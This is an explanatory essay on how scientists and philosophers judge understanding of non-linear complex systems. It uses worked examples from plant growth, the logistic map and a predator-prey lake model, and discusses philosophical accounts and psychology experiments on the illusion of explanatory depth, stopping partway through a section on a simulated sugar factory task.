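# What counts as evidence for understanding a non-linear complex system

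## Non-linear systems and the difference between finding causes and understanding

In a non-linear system, causes do not simply add up. Two causes together may have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, and doubling a cause may not double its effect. Ecosystems, climates, living cells and the neural networks behind modern AI are all non-linear systems. Scientists claim to understand many of these systems at least partly, and they support this claim with several kinds of evidence. Judging that evidence requires distinguishing between finding what causes an outcome and understanding the system that produces it.

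Genes, water, light, temperature and soil nutrients affect a plant's height. A gardener may know all these causes and still be unable to say how much taller or shorter a given plant would grow in a different soil, because that depends on how the causes combine.

Macmillan's *The norm of reaction concept* describes a classic experiment with yarrow (*Achillea*) that shows the difficulty. Botanists took three genetically identical cuttings from each of seven plants and planted one at a low, one at a middle and one at a high elevation. At the low site, the seven plants formed an orderly series from tall to short. This order did not hold at the higher sites. The plant that was tallest at the low and high sites was among the shortest at the middle one. Carr (2014) concludes that nobody could have predicted the heights at the higher sites from growth at the low one, and that height is a non-linear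 function of both genes and environment. Each plant had only one cutting at each site, so chance may explain some of the changes in order. Temperature and season length also vary with elevation, so the experiment does not answer the gardener's question about soil.

### When effects fail to add

Mathematicians define linearity by the principle of superposition. Let x and y be two inputs, let a and b be any two numbers, and let f(x) be the output that x produces. The system is linear if, for every choice of these,

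f(ax + by) = a f(x) + b f(y).

The formula means that scaling an input scales the output by the same factor, and that the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. Where it holds, a scientist can study each input alone and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) illustrates this with the volume knob of a stereo. Turning the knob twice as far increases the volume by twice as much, until the knob is turned too far and the speakers begin to whistle and distort.

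Multiplication is enough to break superposition. Suppose that an imaginary plant's growth in centimetres equals the litres of water it gets times the grams of fertiliser. Three litres of water without fertiliser give no growth, and neither do four grams of fertiliser without water. If superposition held, the two together would give 0 + 0 = 0 centimetres, but the plant grows 3 × 4 = 12 centimetres. An extra litre of water adds no growth if the plant has no fertiliser and 4 centimetres if it has four grams. Scientists call this dependence of one factor's effect on the value of another an interaction.

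A threshold, a level of input at which the output changes abruptly, breaks the rule in another way. If a circuit breaker trips above 10 amperes, a kettle or a heater that draws 6 amperes won't trip it alone, but the two together draw 12 amperes and will.

Feedback does not always make a system non-linear. Caltech's companion page to a control engineering textbook defines feedback as the interaction of two or more dynamical systems (systems that change over time by a rule), connected so that each influences the other. A quantity can also feed back on itself. In a savings account, the balance earns interest, and the interest raises the balance. This loop is linear, because doubling the deposit doubles the later balance. At 10 per cent a year, 100 pounds become 121 after two years, and 200 pounds become 242.

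An animal population with limited food is different, since growth depends both on how many animals there are to breed and on how much room they have left. The standard toy model is the logistic map,

xₜ = r xₜ₋₁ (1 − xₜ₋₁),

where x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible one and r sets the rate of growth. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses it to introduce non-linear feedback: when the previous value is high, the factor 1 − xₜ₋₁ is low and holds the next value back. With r = 2, a population that starts at 0.2 moves to 0.32. One that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.48, where superposition would require 0.64. After another step the two stand at about 0.44 and 0.50, and in the end both settle at 0.5. Doubling the starting population has a large effect at first and none at all in the long run.

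### Sensitive dependence and complexity

The same equation can do the reverse. At r = 2.9 the population still settles on one value, and at r = 3.1 it alternates between two. At r = 3.7 it never settles. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares two runs at this value, one starting from 0.5 and the other from 0.5001. The first step brings them closer, to within 0.00000004 of each other. They stay close for a while, then diverge until one run can't be used to predict the other.

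Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on starting conditions. In the form that characterizes chaos, a small gap d between two starting points grows on average to about d·e^(λt) after time t, where λ is positive, until the gap is as large as the system's range allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on chaos stresses that the equations are deterministic, so a given state always leads to the same successors. Someone who had watched the population only at r = 2.9 would have good evidence that the starting value does not matter, but that conclusion would be badly wrong at r = 3.7.

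The logistic map has a single variable, whereas ecosystems and brains have many. Researchers usually call ecosystems and brains complex systems, although Ladyman, Lambert and Wiesner (2011) point out in *What is a complex system?* that the disciplines share no definition of the term. *Measuring complexity* (2019), which follows Ladyman and Wiesner's later work, separates the conditions for complexity from its products. The conditions are many elements, many interactions among them, disorder, openness to the surroundings, and feedback. The products include non-linearity, robust order and self-organisation, such as the division of labour in a beehive. A system is complex if it meets all the conditions and shows at least one product. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science instead defines a complex dynamical system as one with interdependent parts that evolve non-linearly over time, so non-linearity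 is required.

A non-linear complex system has many parts that influence one another, and their combined effect is not the sum of their separate effects. Such systems occur in many fields. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Steven Strogatz* (2015), names general relativity, fluid mechanics, economics and climate science as fields where superposition, the adding of separate effects, fails.

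### Good nearby, useless far away

Scientists still use linear models of non-linear systems all the time, and these often work because a smooth curve looks straight from close up. Suppose n grams of fertiliser add 10n − n² centimetres to a plant's height, so that a little helps and a lot does harm. At one gram, the plant gains 9 centimetres and the curve's slope is 8 centimetres per gram. A straight line with that slope through that point predicts a gain of 9.8 centimetres at 1.1 grams, close to the true figure of 9.79. At nine grams, the line predicts a gain of 73 centimetres, but the plant gains only 9.

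In this example the error of the straight line is the square of the distance from the starting point, so it is 0.01 for a step of 0.1 and 64 for a step of 8. Smooth functions generally follow this pattern. A Taylor series, which expands a function around a point, has a first-order term proportional to the step and a next term proportional to its square, and the linear model keeps only the first-order term. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (2006) objects to scientists who defend additive models as a "first approximation", because the expansion justifies dropping the other terms only if the behaviour of interest is near the chosen point. Engineers work with the same restriction. IEEE's *Nonlinear systems* describes linear models as valid in a small neighbourhood of an operating point, the state in which a device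 normally runs.

The linear model does not show how small the neighbourhood is in which it holds. An agronomist who tested doses between 0.9 and 1.1 grams would find an almost perfect straight line, because the bend is only a tenth of a millimetre, too small to distinguish from measurement error. Thresholds are even harder to detect from a limited range. The circuit breaker shows no response between 0 and 10 amperes, so even perfect measurements at 6 amperes would not indicate what happens at 12. A close fit in the tested range is therefore weak evidence about any other range, unless there is a separate reason to think that the system works the same way there.

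Interactions also contribute relatively little when the changes are small. The first imaginary plant's growth in centimetres is litres of water times grams of fertiliser, so it grows 12 centimetres with 3 litres and 4 grams. Adding 0.1 litres and 0.1 grams raises growth to 12.71 centimetres. The extra water alone would have added 0.4 and the extra fertiliser alone 0.3, so the interaction adds only 0.01. Doubling both original amounts raises growth to 48 centimetres. Each doubling alone would have added 12, so the interaction adds another 12.

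### Causes, shares and understanding

Someone who studies a system can succeed at three different things, and in ordinary speech the word "explain" covers all of them.

The least demanding task is to find that a factor is a cause, meaning that changing it would, in at least some circumstances, change the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) discusses a fire investigator who does this by establishing that a house burned down because of faulty wiring, not lightning or a cigarette. Lewontin treats choosing between rival causes as a separate problem. A physician may ask whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from many ordinary genes acting together with the environment, and that question can have an either-or answer. The question of whether genes or soil made a plant grow has no such answer, because every plant needs both.

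Attribution goes further and divides the outcome, or the variation in it, into shares. We can ask how much of one plant's height is due to water, or how much of the variation in height across a field goes with differences in water. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports wide agreement that singling out genes or environment for credit makes no sense in an individual case, but that one of them may be responsible for more of the variation in a population. In the case of the doubled plant, we could credit water and fertiliser with 12 centimetres each of the extra 36, but the last 12 come from the combination. This is why Lewontin denies that interacting causes have measurable shares in a single event.

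Understanding, in the sense that matters most for evidence, is the ability to correctly answer a range of questions about what would happen, or would have happened, if some factor were different. Philosophers disagree over whether understanding requires more than this ability. But several start from cases like the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding, in which car mechanics can anticipate how changing one part of an engine will or won't affect the others. The entry also reports Duncan Pritchard's argument that someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides knows the cause, but will keep asking questions until she grasps how it produces them.

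In a linear system, the same numbers are enough for both attribution and understanding. If a plant grew 2 centimetres per litre of water plus 3 centimetres per gram of fertiliser, then with 3 litres and 2 grams, water and fertiliser would each contribute 6 centimetres. Another litre would add 2 centimetres regardless of how much water or fertiliser the plant already had. With the two coefficients, we can calculate both what each input contributed and what changing the inputs would do. This may be why people so easily treat attribution as understanding.

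In a non-linear system, someone can understand how the system works without being able to divide a result among its causes, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose growth in centimetres equals litres of water times grams of fertiliser. Someone who knows this can predict the growth from any combination (5 litres and 2 grams give 10 centimetres) but can't say how much of it is due to each. An agronomist may have measured precisely how much of the variation in growth across a field is associated with water, yet have no idea what would happen in a soil not found in that field.

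Understanding the yarrow would begin with what geneticists call a norm of reaction, a table that gives the resulting trait for each combination of genes and environment. The experiment filled in 21 entries, for seven plants at three elevations. A botanist can use these entries to answer what-if questions about those plants at those sites. The botanist can't use them alone to predict growth at a fourth site, or in a new soil at one of the original three, without either growing more cuttings under the new conditions or knowing something about how the plant works that applies beyond the cases in the table.

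### Neural networks as non-linear systems

A trained neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by constants called weights, adds up the results, and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear step, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, to produce its activation. During training, a program gradually adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs better fit a large set of examples. Afterwards the weights usually stay fixed, while the activations change with the input. Without the non-linear step, a single layer could compute whatever a stack of layers computes. If one layer doubles its input and the next triples it, one layer that multiplies by six does the same. More generally, if W₁ and W₂ are the tables of weights of two layers, then W₂(W₁x) =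 (W₂W₁)x, and W₂W₁ is another table of weights. Most networks also add constant offsets, but linear layers with offsets combine into one in the same way. With the non-linear step, two units are enough to break superposition. If one computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the next layer adds them, then the inputs 1 and −1 each give 1, but their sum, 0, gives 0, where superposition would require 2.

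Such a network presents the gardener's problem more clearly, because a researcher who has the weights has every cause and the exact rule by which they combine, which no botanist has for a plant. She can run the network on any input and read off the result, but she may still be unable to predict what changing an input or a weight would do. A language model adds a feedback loop when it writes text, because each word it produces becomes part of its next input.

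Researchers who say they understand a non-linear system, such as a lake, a climate or a neural network, cite several kinds of evidence. Some estimate how much each cause contributed to an outcome. Others forecast what the system will do and compare the forecast with what happens, build a simulation that reproduces its behaviour, or build a model simple enough to work through by hand. Experimenters change or remove a part and record the effects. In neural networks, they can also record the internal activations and try to work out what those represent.

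## What philosophers take understanding to be, and the tests that follow

Whether a good forecast or a successful experiment is evidence of understanding depends on what understanding is. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern study of scientific explanation, thought that philosophers of science could ignore this question because he took understanding to be a subjective by-product of science (*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, 2022). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits much of the change since then to the philosopher Henk de Regt, who argued that people can feel that they understand something without understanding it, and vice versa. If he is right, a test of understanding has to look for something other than the feeling. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what that is, and each implies a different test.

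### A lake with predators and prey

A model that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra devised independently in the 1920s is simple enough to show how the tests differ. Let x be the number of prey fish in a lake and y the number of predators. They change over time at the rates

dx/dt = ax − bxy
dy/dt = cxy − my.

Prey multiply at the rate a, and predators die at the rate m. The product xy stands for how often the two meet, and these meetings kill prey and feed predators. This product makes the system non-linear.

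Suppose that a = 1, b = 0.02, c = 0.001 and m = 0.5, with time in years. The number of prey stays constant when there are a/b = 50 predators, and the number of predators stays constant when there are m/c = 500 prey. If both species are present but don't start at exactly these numbers, their populations rise and fall in endless cycles, averaging 500 prey and 50 predators over each full cycle.

If fishing removes both species at a rate of 0.2 a year, the growth rate of the prey drops to 0.8 and the death rate of the predators rises to 0.7. The average populations become 0.7/0.001 = 700 prey and 0.8/0.02 = 40 predators, so fishing increases the average number of prey. Volterra used this result to explain why predators made up a larger share of the Adriatic catch when the First World War reduced fishing.

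### Understanding as an ability

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, follows Ludwig Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability, not an experience or a state of mind. On this view, understanding something means being able to answer what-if questions about it correctly, which requires knowing what depends on what.

Kuorikoski and Ylikoski (2015), in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, develop this idea into a full account. On their account, people understand the aspects of a thing about which they can draw correct what-if inferences, and the number and precision of those inferences determine how much they understand. An angler who knows only that predators go hungry when prey are scarce understands a little about the lake, and a biologist who can work out the 700 and the 40 understands more. Correct answers also matter more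 when they concern aspects that are important in theory or in practice.

On this account, every explanation answers a question about a difference. For example, a biologist might ask why a lake has 700 prey instead of 500, or why the numbers cycle instead of holding steady. Fishing explains only the first difference. A biologist's claim to "understand the lake" is therefore vague until she specifies which differences she can explain.

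Kuorikoski and Ylikoski also hold that the criteria for understanding are public. We can't look into a mechanic's mind, so we decide whether she understands engines by watching what she can infer about them. She may well need a good mental model of an engine, but we judge that model by her performance. Public criteria make it possible to tell understanding from the sense of understanding, which psychologists have found to be an unreliable guide to whether someone understands.

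Ylikoski describes three ways in which people can demonstrate the ability, one of which is control. A lake manager who wants more predators can get them by restricting fishing. The wider the range of results she can bring about, the better she understands the lake, other things being equal. Someone who understands a device well enough can repair it or build a new one. But Ylikoski does not make control the final criterion, because nobody can intervene in the past or in much of the present.

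Where people can't intervene, they can still show understanding by making predictions, including predictions about imaginary situations. Predictions that cover a wider range of circumstances or are more precise are stronger evidence. But Ylikoski refuses to equate understanding with predictive power. In the lake example, someone with a long record of catches might forecast the next peak from the calendar but be unable to predict what would happen once the boats arrived.

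The remaining way to demonstrate understanding is to explain. An old fisherman may manage the lake well and predict its good years without being able to say how he does it. In everyday life we would say he understands the lake, but Ylikoski argues that science requires people to make their knowledge explicit by stating the underlying principles and answering questions about why things happen. The more of these questions a person can answer, and the more varied they are, the deeper the person's understanding.

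The account also allows understanding to belong to a system larger than one person. If a biologist needs a computer to work out the consequences of her assumptions, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski regard the two as a single system and attribute the understanding to that system. To find out what the computer contributes, they would compare the correct what-if inferences she can draw with it and without it.

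But a person can be skilled with a model without understanding the thing it models. A mathematician could prove theorems about the two equations and learn nothing about any lake. Conversely, someone who only runs another person's simulation may get correct answers without knowing what would happen if part of the program changed, or which lakes it applies to. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) allows for this by including the ability to explain a claim's assumptions and limitations, and to reject the claim when necessary, among the dimensions of understanding.

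### Seeing consequences without calculating

De Regt also ties understanding to what scientists can do, specifically with a theory. In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, De Regt and Dieks (2005) proposed a criterion for when a theory is intelligible and argued that the theories that meet it can change over time. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, gives the developed criterion. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. They understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is free of contradiction.

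The lake equations meet this criterion for anyone who can reason as follows. When both species are scarce, the prey increase because few are eaten, while the predators starve. Once there are more than 500 prey, the predators increase too. Once there are more than 50 predators, the prey begin to decline. When the prey fall below 500, the predators decline as well, and soon both are scarce again. This argument derives the cycle and the order of its stages solely from whether each rate of change is positive or negative.

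Such reasoning is especially valuable for equations that nobody can solve. No formula made of familiar functions, such as sines and exponentials, gives the model's number of prey at a given time, and the same is true of most non-linear equations. If understanding required exact solutions, hardly anyone would understand a non-linear system. A computer can approximate how the lake changes from year to year, but each run covers only one starting point and one set of constants, while the qualitative argument covers all of them.

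It shows that the populations cycle, but not whether the cycles repeat exactly, die away or grow. Settling that requires showing that the quantity cx − m ln x + by − a ln y never changes, which takes some algebra.

Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, thinks that de Regt demands too much. He imagines someone who can follow the derivation that explains why an aeroplane stays in the air, but who is very bad at producing derivations of her own. Newman believes that she understands why the plane stays up. If understanding comes in degrees, we can agree with him and add that she understands less than an engineer who could also produce the derivation for a new wing. The review of de Regt's book raises the concern that he demands too little, since a story made up to fit the facts could also be intelligible, consistent and in agreement with observation. Someone could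 say, for instance, that the prey increased because fishing frightened them into breeding. To expose the story, one would have to test it on a case that it was not made up to fit, such as a lake with fishing boats but no predators, where the equations imply that fishing would slow the growth of the prey population.

### Knowing an explanation or compressing the facts

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kareem Khalifa holds that to understand something is to know a correct explanation of it. In his view, this requires no special ability, only the ordinary skills scientists use to test explanations and discard the bad ones.

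On Khalifa's view, an examiner would first ask the biologist to explain the effect of fishing. She might answer that when prey multiply more slowly, fewer predators can control them, and that when predators die faster, they need more prey to keep up their numbers. The examiner would then ask how she knows, and how she ruled out rival explanations such as a disease among the predators. On the ability account, these later questions matter only if they affect her other answers.

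The usual objection is that people can know an explanation without understanding it. Newman, arguing against a similar account by J. D. Trout, describes a physics novice who has memorised the law of refraction and the fact that rainbows follow from it. Newman thinks the novice doesn't understand rainbows, just as someone who has memorised one grandmaster game doesn't understand how to win at chess. Bradford Skow makes the same point with a person who knows that litmus paper turned red because someone dipped it in acid, but not how acid turns it red. Stephen Grimm replies that this standard would rule out most everyday understanding. Knowing that chopping onions makes our eyes water seems to be some understanding, even if we know nothing about the chemistry.

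If we judge understanding by answers to what-if questions, both sides are partly right. The person with the litmus paper knows that it would not have turned red without the acid, but can answer almost no other what-if question. This test doesn't settle whether it matters how people got their answers. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia miraculously turns every error in a history book into a truth, and claims that the reader could understand the history. Khalifa and others think that nobody can understand the world by such luck. A scientist whose model has been right so far by chance is in a similar position. An examiner who asks only a few questions can't tell her from a scientist whose model is right for good reasons.

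Daniel Wilkenfeld proposes that understanding is a matter of compression. Roughly, a person understands a thing better if she can regenerate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. Fifty years of monthly counts of predators and prey come to 1,200 numbers. If the model fitted the lake perfectly, someone could reproduce them all from the two equations, four constants and two starting values. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents this view as complementary to de Regt's, because a good graph, for example, can both compress information and help people reason qualitatively.

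A short description must also regenerate the right sort of information. When the cycles are small, each population roughly follows a sine wave. Seven numbers (an average, a height and a starting phase for each species, plus one period for both) would then compress the record about as well as the equations do. But they couldn't be used to predict what happens when the boats arrive. Compressing the record is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and compressing the answers to what-if questions is much stronger evidence.

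### Whether false models can give understanding

The lake equations leave out seasons, chance and disease, so they are false of every real lake. In the model, prey without predators would multiply for ever, and a predator surrounded by prey would never be full. Philosophers call such deliberate distortions idealisations, and they disagree about whether someone who reasons with them can understand the real system.

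Catherine Elgin thinks that understanding does not have to be true in the way knowledge does. She compares an idealisation to a paint sample, which may differ slightly from the shade on the wall but still gives access to it. Angela Potochnik argues that the world's causal networks are too complicated for limited minds, so scientists pick out the patterns that interest them and misrepresent the rest. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, likewise treats a theory's intelligibility, rather than its truth, as the crucial condition for understanding, and allows for openly fictional models.

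Michael Strevens gives idealisations a more modest role. In the ideal gas law, physicists set the long-range forces between molecules to zero, which Strevens takes as a way of showing that these forces make no difference to the behaviour the law explains. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski agree that a model need not be true as a whole, but they insist that an explanation must be right about what depends on what. Some assumptions state these dependences, and others only make the mathematics manageable. To test whether a result rests on an assumption of the second kind, modellers replace the assumption with a different one, which may be just as false. If the result changes, it was an artefact of the original assumption.

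Their example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of agents on a checkerboard move whenever they dislike the mix of their neighbours. The board becomes highly segregated even if the agents only want to avoid being in a small minority (less than a third, for example). This still happens under most, but not all, changes to the size of the neighbourhood and the agents' preferences.

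The same check works on the lake. Suppose that food limits the prey to 2,000, so that their growth rate is a(1 − x/2,000) instead of a. The populations then swing less and less until they settle at 500 prey and 37.5 predators. With fishing at a rate of 0.2, they settle at 700 prey and 22.5 predators. The endless cycles were therefore an artefact of assuming unlimited food, but the claim that fishing raises prey numbers and lowers predator numbers still holds. It might not hold under every other change, which is why Kuorikoski and Ylikoski want modellers to try a whole family of models before they trust an explanation.

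Collin Rice (2016), in *Factive scientific understanding without accurate representation*, doubts that scientists can always sort a model into true and false parts in this way. He argues that many models are distorted throughout. Such a model can still yield true information about what would happen if things were different, for instance because very different systems share the same large-scale behaviour. On Rice's view, understanding must therefore be true, but the model that provides it need not be.

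Much of this disagreement is about where an account of understanding should require truth, since all these philosophers accept that people can learn from false models. The disagreement matters more in practice when a theory's central claim is false. Joseph Priestley explained burning as the release of a substance called phlogiston, which does not exist. Newman notes that on Trout's account Priestley failed to understand combustion. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's standard, he understood as much as he could correctly infer. He could predict that a candle in a sealed jar would go out, but anyone who used his theory to explain why metals gain weight when they burn would go wrong.

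### The lookup table

If only correct answers matter, a list of them seems to be enough. Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a store of every sensible conversation up to a certain length. He concluded that it would have no intelligence at all. Suppose we give a similar table, with the right answer to every what-if question about the lake, to a clerk who knows nothing about fish and finds each answer by its number. Ylikoski writes that the ability can have various foundations as long as the performance is correct, so it seems he would have to credit the clerk with understanding, or at least the clerk and the table together.

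*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* describes an imaginary oracle whose predictions are always true. Scientists would find it enormously useful, but they would not be satisfied with it, because they would also want to know how the predictions come about.

One reply is that nobody could make the table. The lake model has four constants, two starting numbers and a rate of fishing. With only ten values for each, the table would need ten million entries for a single date. Any real table has gaps, and people who fill them by following the pattern will sometimes make large errors. Suppose the clerk's table gives averages of 500, 700 and 900 prey for fishing rates of 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Following the pattern gives 1,700 prey at a rate of 1.2. Someone who understands the equations sees at once that there would be none, because the boats would remove prey faster than the prey could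 breed, and the predators would die out too.

This reply doesn't deal with a complete table, which is logically possible but impossible in practice. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski come closest to addressing one when they discuss a completely wrong model that gives correct answers by accident. In their view, a model represents something to the extent that people can use the model to draw correct inferences about that thing. A model that reliably supported correct what-if inferences would therefore represent the real dependencies, whatever its makers intended. They concede that success by pure accident is logically possible, but they know of no case. Their argument implies that a complete table in the clerk's hands would represent the lake. Many people will find this hard to accept, since the clerk still has no idea why any of the answers is right.

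We could instead require more than correct answers. The clerk compresses nothing and can't recognise any consequence before looking it up, so he fails both Wilkenfeld's standard and de Regt's. But then no list of correct answers could prove understanding, and an examiner would have to find out how the person arrives at them. A simpler solution is to treat the answers as evidence of an ability that extends beyond the examination. Correct answers are then good evidence only when the candidate could not have stored them, for example because nobody could have foreseen the questions.

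In *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, Siegel argues that the number of what-if questions an account answers does not fully measure understanding, even when nobody uses a table to answer them. He borrows a story from David Lewis, who writes a letter of recommendation that gets a candidate a job. The candidate meets a partner there, and they have children and grandchildren. One account lists these steps. Another says that the letter caused the grandchildren to exist, and adds that Lewis admired the candidate's dissertation, that the letter went by post, and that a member of the hiring committee admired Lewis. Siegel argues that both accounts answer the same number of what-if questions, but only the first makes the outcome intelligible.

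But the two accounts don't answer the same questions. Only the one with the steps lets us work out what would have happened if the candidate had taken the job and never met the partner. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski already say that some questions matter more than others, so they can accept Siegel's verdict on the story. If they do, a count of correct answers no longer measures understanding by itself, and someone has to decide which questions are important.

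### A graded test for people and machines

In *Towards a benchmark for scientific understanding in humans and machines* (2024), Kristian González Barman, Sascha Caron, Tom Claassen and Henk de Regt adopt a behavioural view of understanding so that the same test can apply to a student, a scientist or an AI system. They propose to build a benchmark, a standard set of questions at several levels of difficulty.

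The lowest level consists of requests for information, such as what happens to predators when prey are scarce. A candidate could answer that by remembering a sentence from a textbook. At the next level, she has to select and arrange what she knows to explain something, such as why predators made up more of the catch from the lake when fishing declined. Questions at the highest level are about what would happen if circumstances were different.

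The grading reflects a reasonable view of what is hard, but the form of a question does not guarantee its difficulty. For example, "What would happen if fishing increased?" is a what-if question, but its answer is in many textbooks. A language model trained on those textbooks might simply repeat the answer, as might a student who had memorised it. A correct answer to a question at the highest level is therefore good evidence of understanding only if the question is also new to the candidate.

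An examiner could ask, for example, what would happen if the boats took only predators, again at a rate of 0.2. The average number of predators would not change, because the growth rate of the prey is still 1 and it still takes 50 predators to hold them steady. The average number of prey would rise to 700. A candidate might expect fewer predators, especially if she remembers that fishing harms them, so one who gets the answer right and can explain it has probably not just recalled the textbook result.

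## Experiments on people who face complex systems

Setting new what-if questions and checking the answers takes effort, so we usually judge whether people understand a system by easier signs, such as whether they feel sure they understand it, explain it fluently or run it successfully. Psychologists have tested whether people who show these signs can also answer questions about the system, and often they can't, even when the system is much simpler than a lake.

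### Confidence before and after explaining

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported experiments on how well people think they understand devices such as zippers and can openers. Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* describes how participants first learned to rate their understanding from 1 to 7 by seeing explanations of a crossbow that would deserve a 1, a 4 and a 7. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they then rated their understanding of 48 items and wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work. Finally, they answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism and read an expert's explanation.

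Ylikoski reports that participants re-rated their original understanding after each of these stages. The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the illusion of explanatory depth. They did not attribute it to general overconfidence, because people judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories much more accurately.

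Keil suggests several reasons why people overestimate how well they understand things. Someone looking at a bicycle can see how the parts connect, and may mistake what she sees for something she knows. Someone who knows what a car's brakes do may assume that she also knows how the brake lines and pads do it. People also rarely have to explain how things work, so they seldom find out that they can't.

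Trying to explain one device can lower people's ratings of how well they understand others. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one and rate all six again. The average rating of the explained device fell from 3.99 to 3.60. Ratings of the other five fell from 3.99 to 3.45, although people hadn't tried to explain them. In a later experiment, people also lowered their ratings of unrelated things, such as zippers after explaining earthquakes. Mills and Keil (2004) hold that trying to explain a device makes people aware of the gaps in their knowledge of it, but this can't fully account for the lower ratings of things people hadn't tried to explain.

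Meyers and colleagues also had some people copy out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Their ratings fell too, from 3.56 to 3.37 in one experiment, about half the drop among those who explained a device. Wilson objects that participants re-rated all the devices on one page, which encouraged them to compare the devices. In her own experiment, people explained six of twelve devices, and their ratings fell more for the six they didn't explain. When she repeated the procedure a week later, explaining lowered the ratings again, by more than the first time.

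Some of the early confidence may come from misreading the first rating question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) argue in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that this misreading leads people to rate themselves too highly. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not a lesson on radio waves. In their second experiment, however, Meyers and colleagues told people from the start to rate their ability to state how each step causes the next. Ratings for the device people explained still fell, from 3.47 to 3.11.

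If a person rates her understanding lower than before but her knowledge hasn't changed, at least one of her ratings must be wrong. We can't tell from the fall alone which one it is, or how much she can explain. For that we need to compare her confidence with her performance. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text* (2025) made this comparison in three experiments on learning about natural selection. People who read an introduction to the topic became more confident in line with what they had learned. Warning them that the topic was complex made no difference, but a test with feedback before they read improved the match between confidence and knowledge. Confidence can therefore follow learning quite well, though someone who starts out too confident may remain so.

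Even people who discover their ignorance may not change their conclusions. In a replication whose plan they had registered in advance, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) asked people to explain how political policies would work. Participants became more aware of their ignorance, but the results suggest that explaining is unlikely to make their political views more moderate.

### Whether scientists make the same mistake

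The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is bad evidence because people are generally overconfident. He concluded that we should give up the notion of understanding. Ylikoski points out that Trout cites no research on explanations, and that other psychologists have challenged the evidence for a general overconfidence bias. The experiments by Rozenblit and Keil support Trout's distrust of this sense without relying on such a bias. But if understanding is an ability, we can test it without asking people how they feel, so the experiments don't support giving up the notion.

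Scientists have more training than the people in these experiments, but Ylikoski expects them to make the same mistake. They have the same minds as everyone else, and at the edge of research they have no expert explanation to compare with their own. Journals give detailed rules for presenting data and methods but none for presenting explanations, which often end up as vague remarks in the discussion section. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other specialities whose understanding they can't test and who have reasons to exaggerate it. When scientists choose what to work on, they judge what a theory might explain one day, which is even harder to assess than what it explains now.

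He also lists confusions that could produce the illusion. One is to assume that every fact about an event's causal history improves our understanding of it. A biologist could find out where every fish in a lake hatched and still not know why fishing raises the number of prey. Scientists may also think they understand familiar things, because they look for an explanation only when something surprises them. And they may confuse how confident they are that a hypothesis is true with how much it explains.

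Ylikoski presents all this as testable hypotheses and admits that he found little direct evidence. Others share the suspicion. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, notes recent views that scientists may not differ much from lay people, whose explanations are coarse and full of gaps. *The Flatland Fallacy* lists misleading feelings of understanding among the reasons psychologists settle for explanations with too few dimensions.

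As a remedy, Ylikoski suggests rewriting explanations as deductive arguments, which forces scientists to state their assumptions and exactly what they are explaining. This would not catch circular explanations, since a circular argument is logically valid. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) replies to the general worry about such illusions by arguing that scientists who treat every explanation as provisional know its limits. Heck also recommends preregistration and formal models for exposing illusions. A formal model helps because it commits its author to definite answers that may turn out to be wrong.

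### Running a sugar factory

Successful control might seem better evidence of understanding than confidence, since a system doesn't respond to its manager's confidence. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge* (1984), Berry and Broadbent tested whether people who can control a system can also answer questions about it. In one task, participants managed a simulated sugar factory, choosing the number of workers each round to try to keep output at 9,000 tons.

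Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the equation behind the factory:

Pₜ = 2Wₜ − Pₜ₋₁.

Here P is the output in thousands of tons and W is the number of workers in hundreds. Both must lie between 1 and 12. In about two thirds of the rounds, the program also moves the output up or down by 1,000 tons at random.

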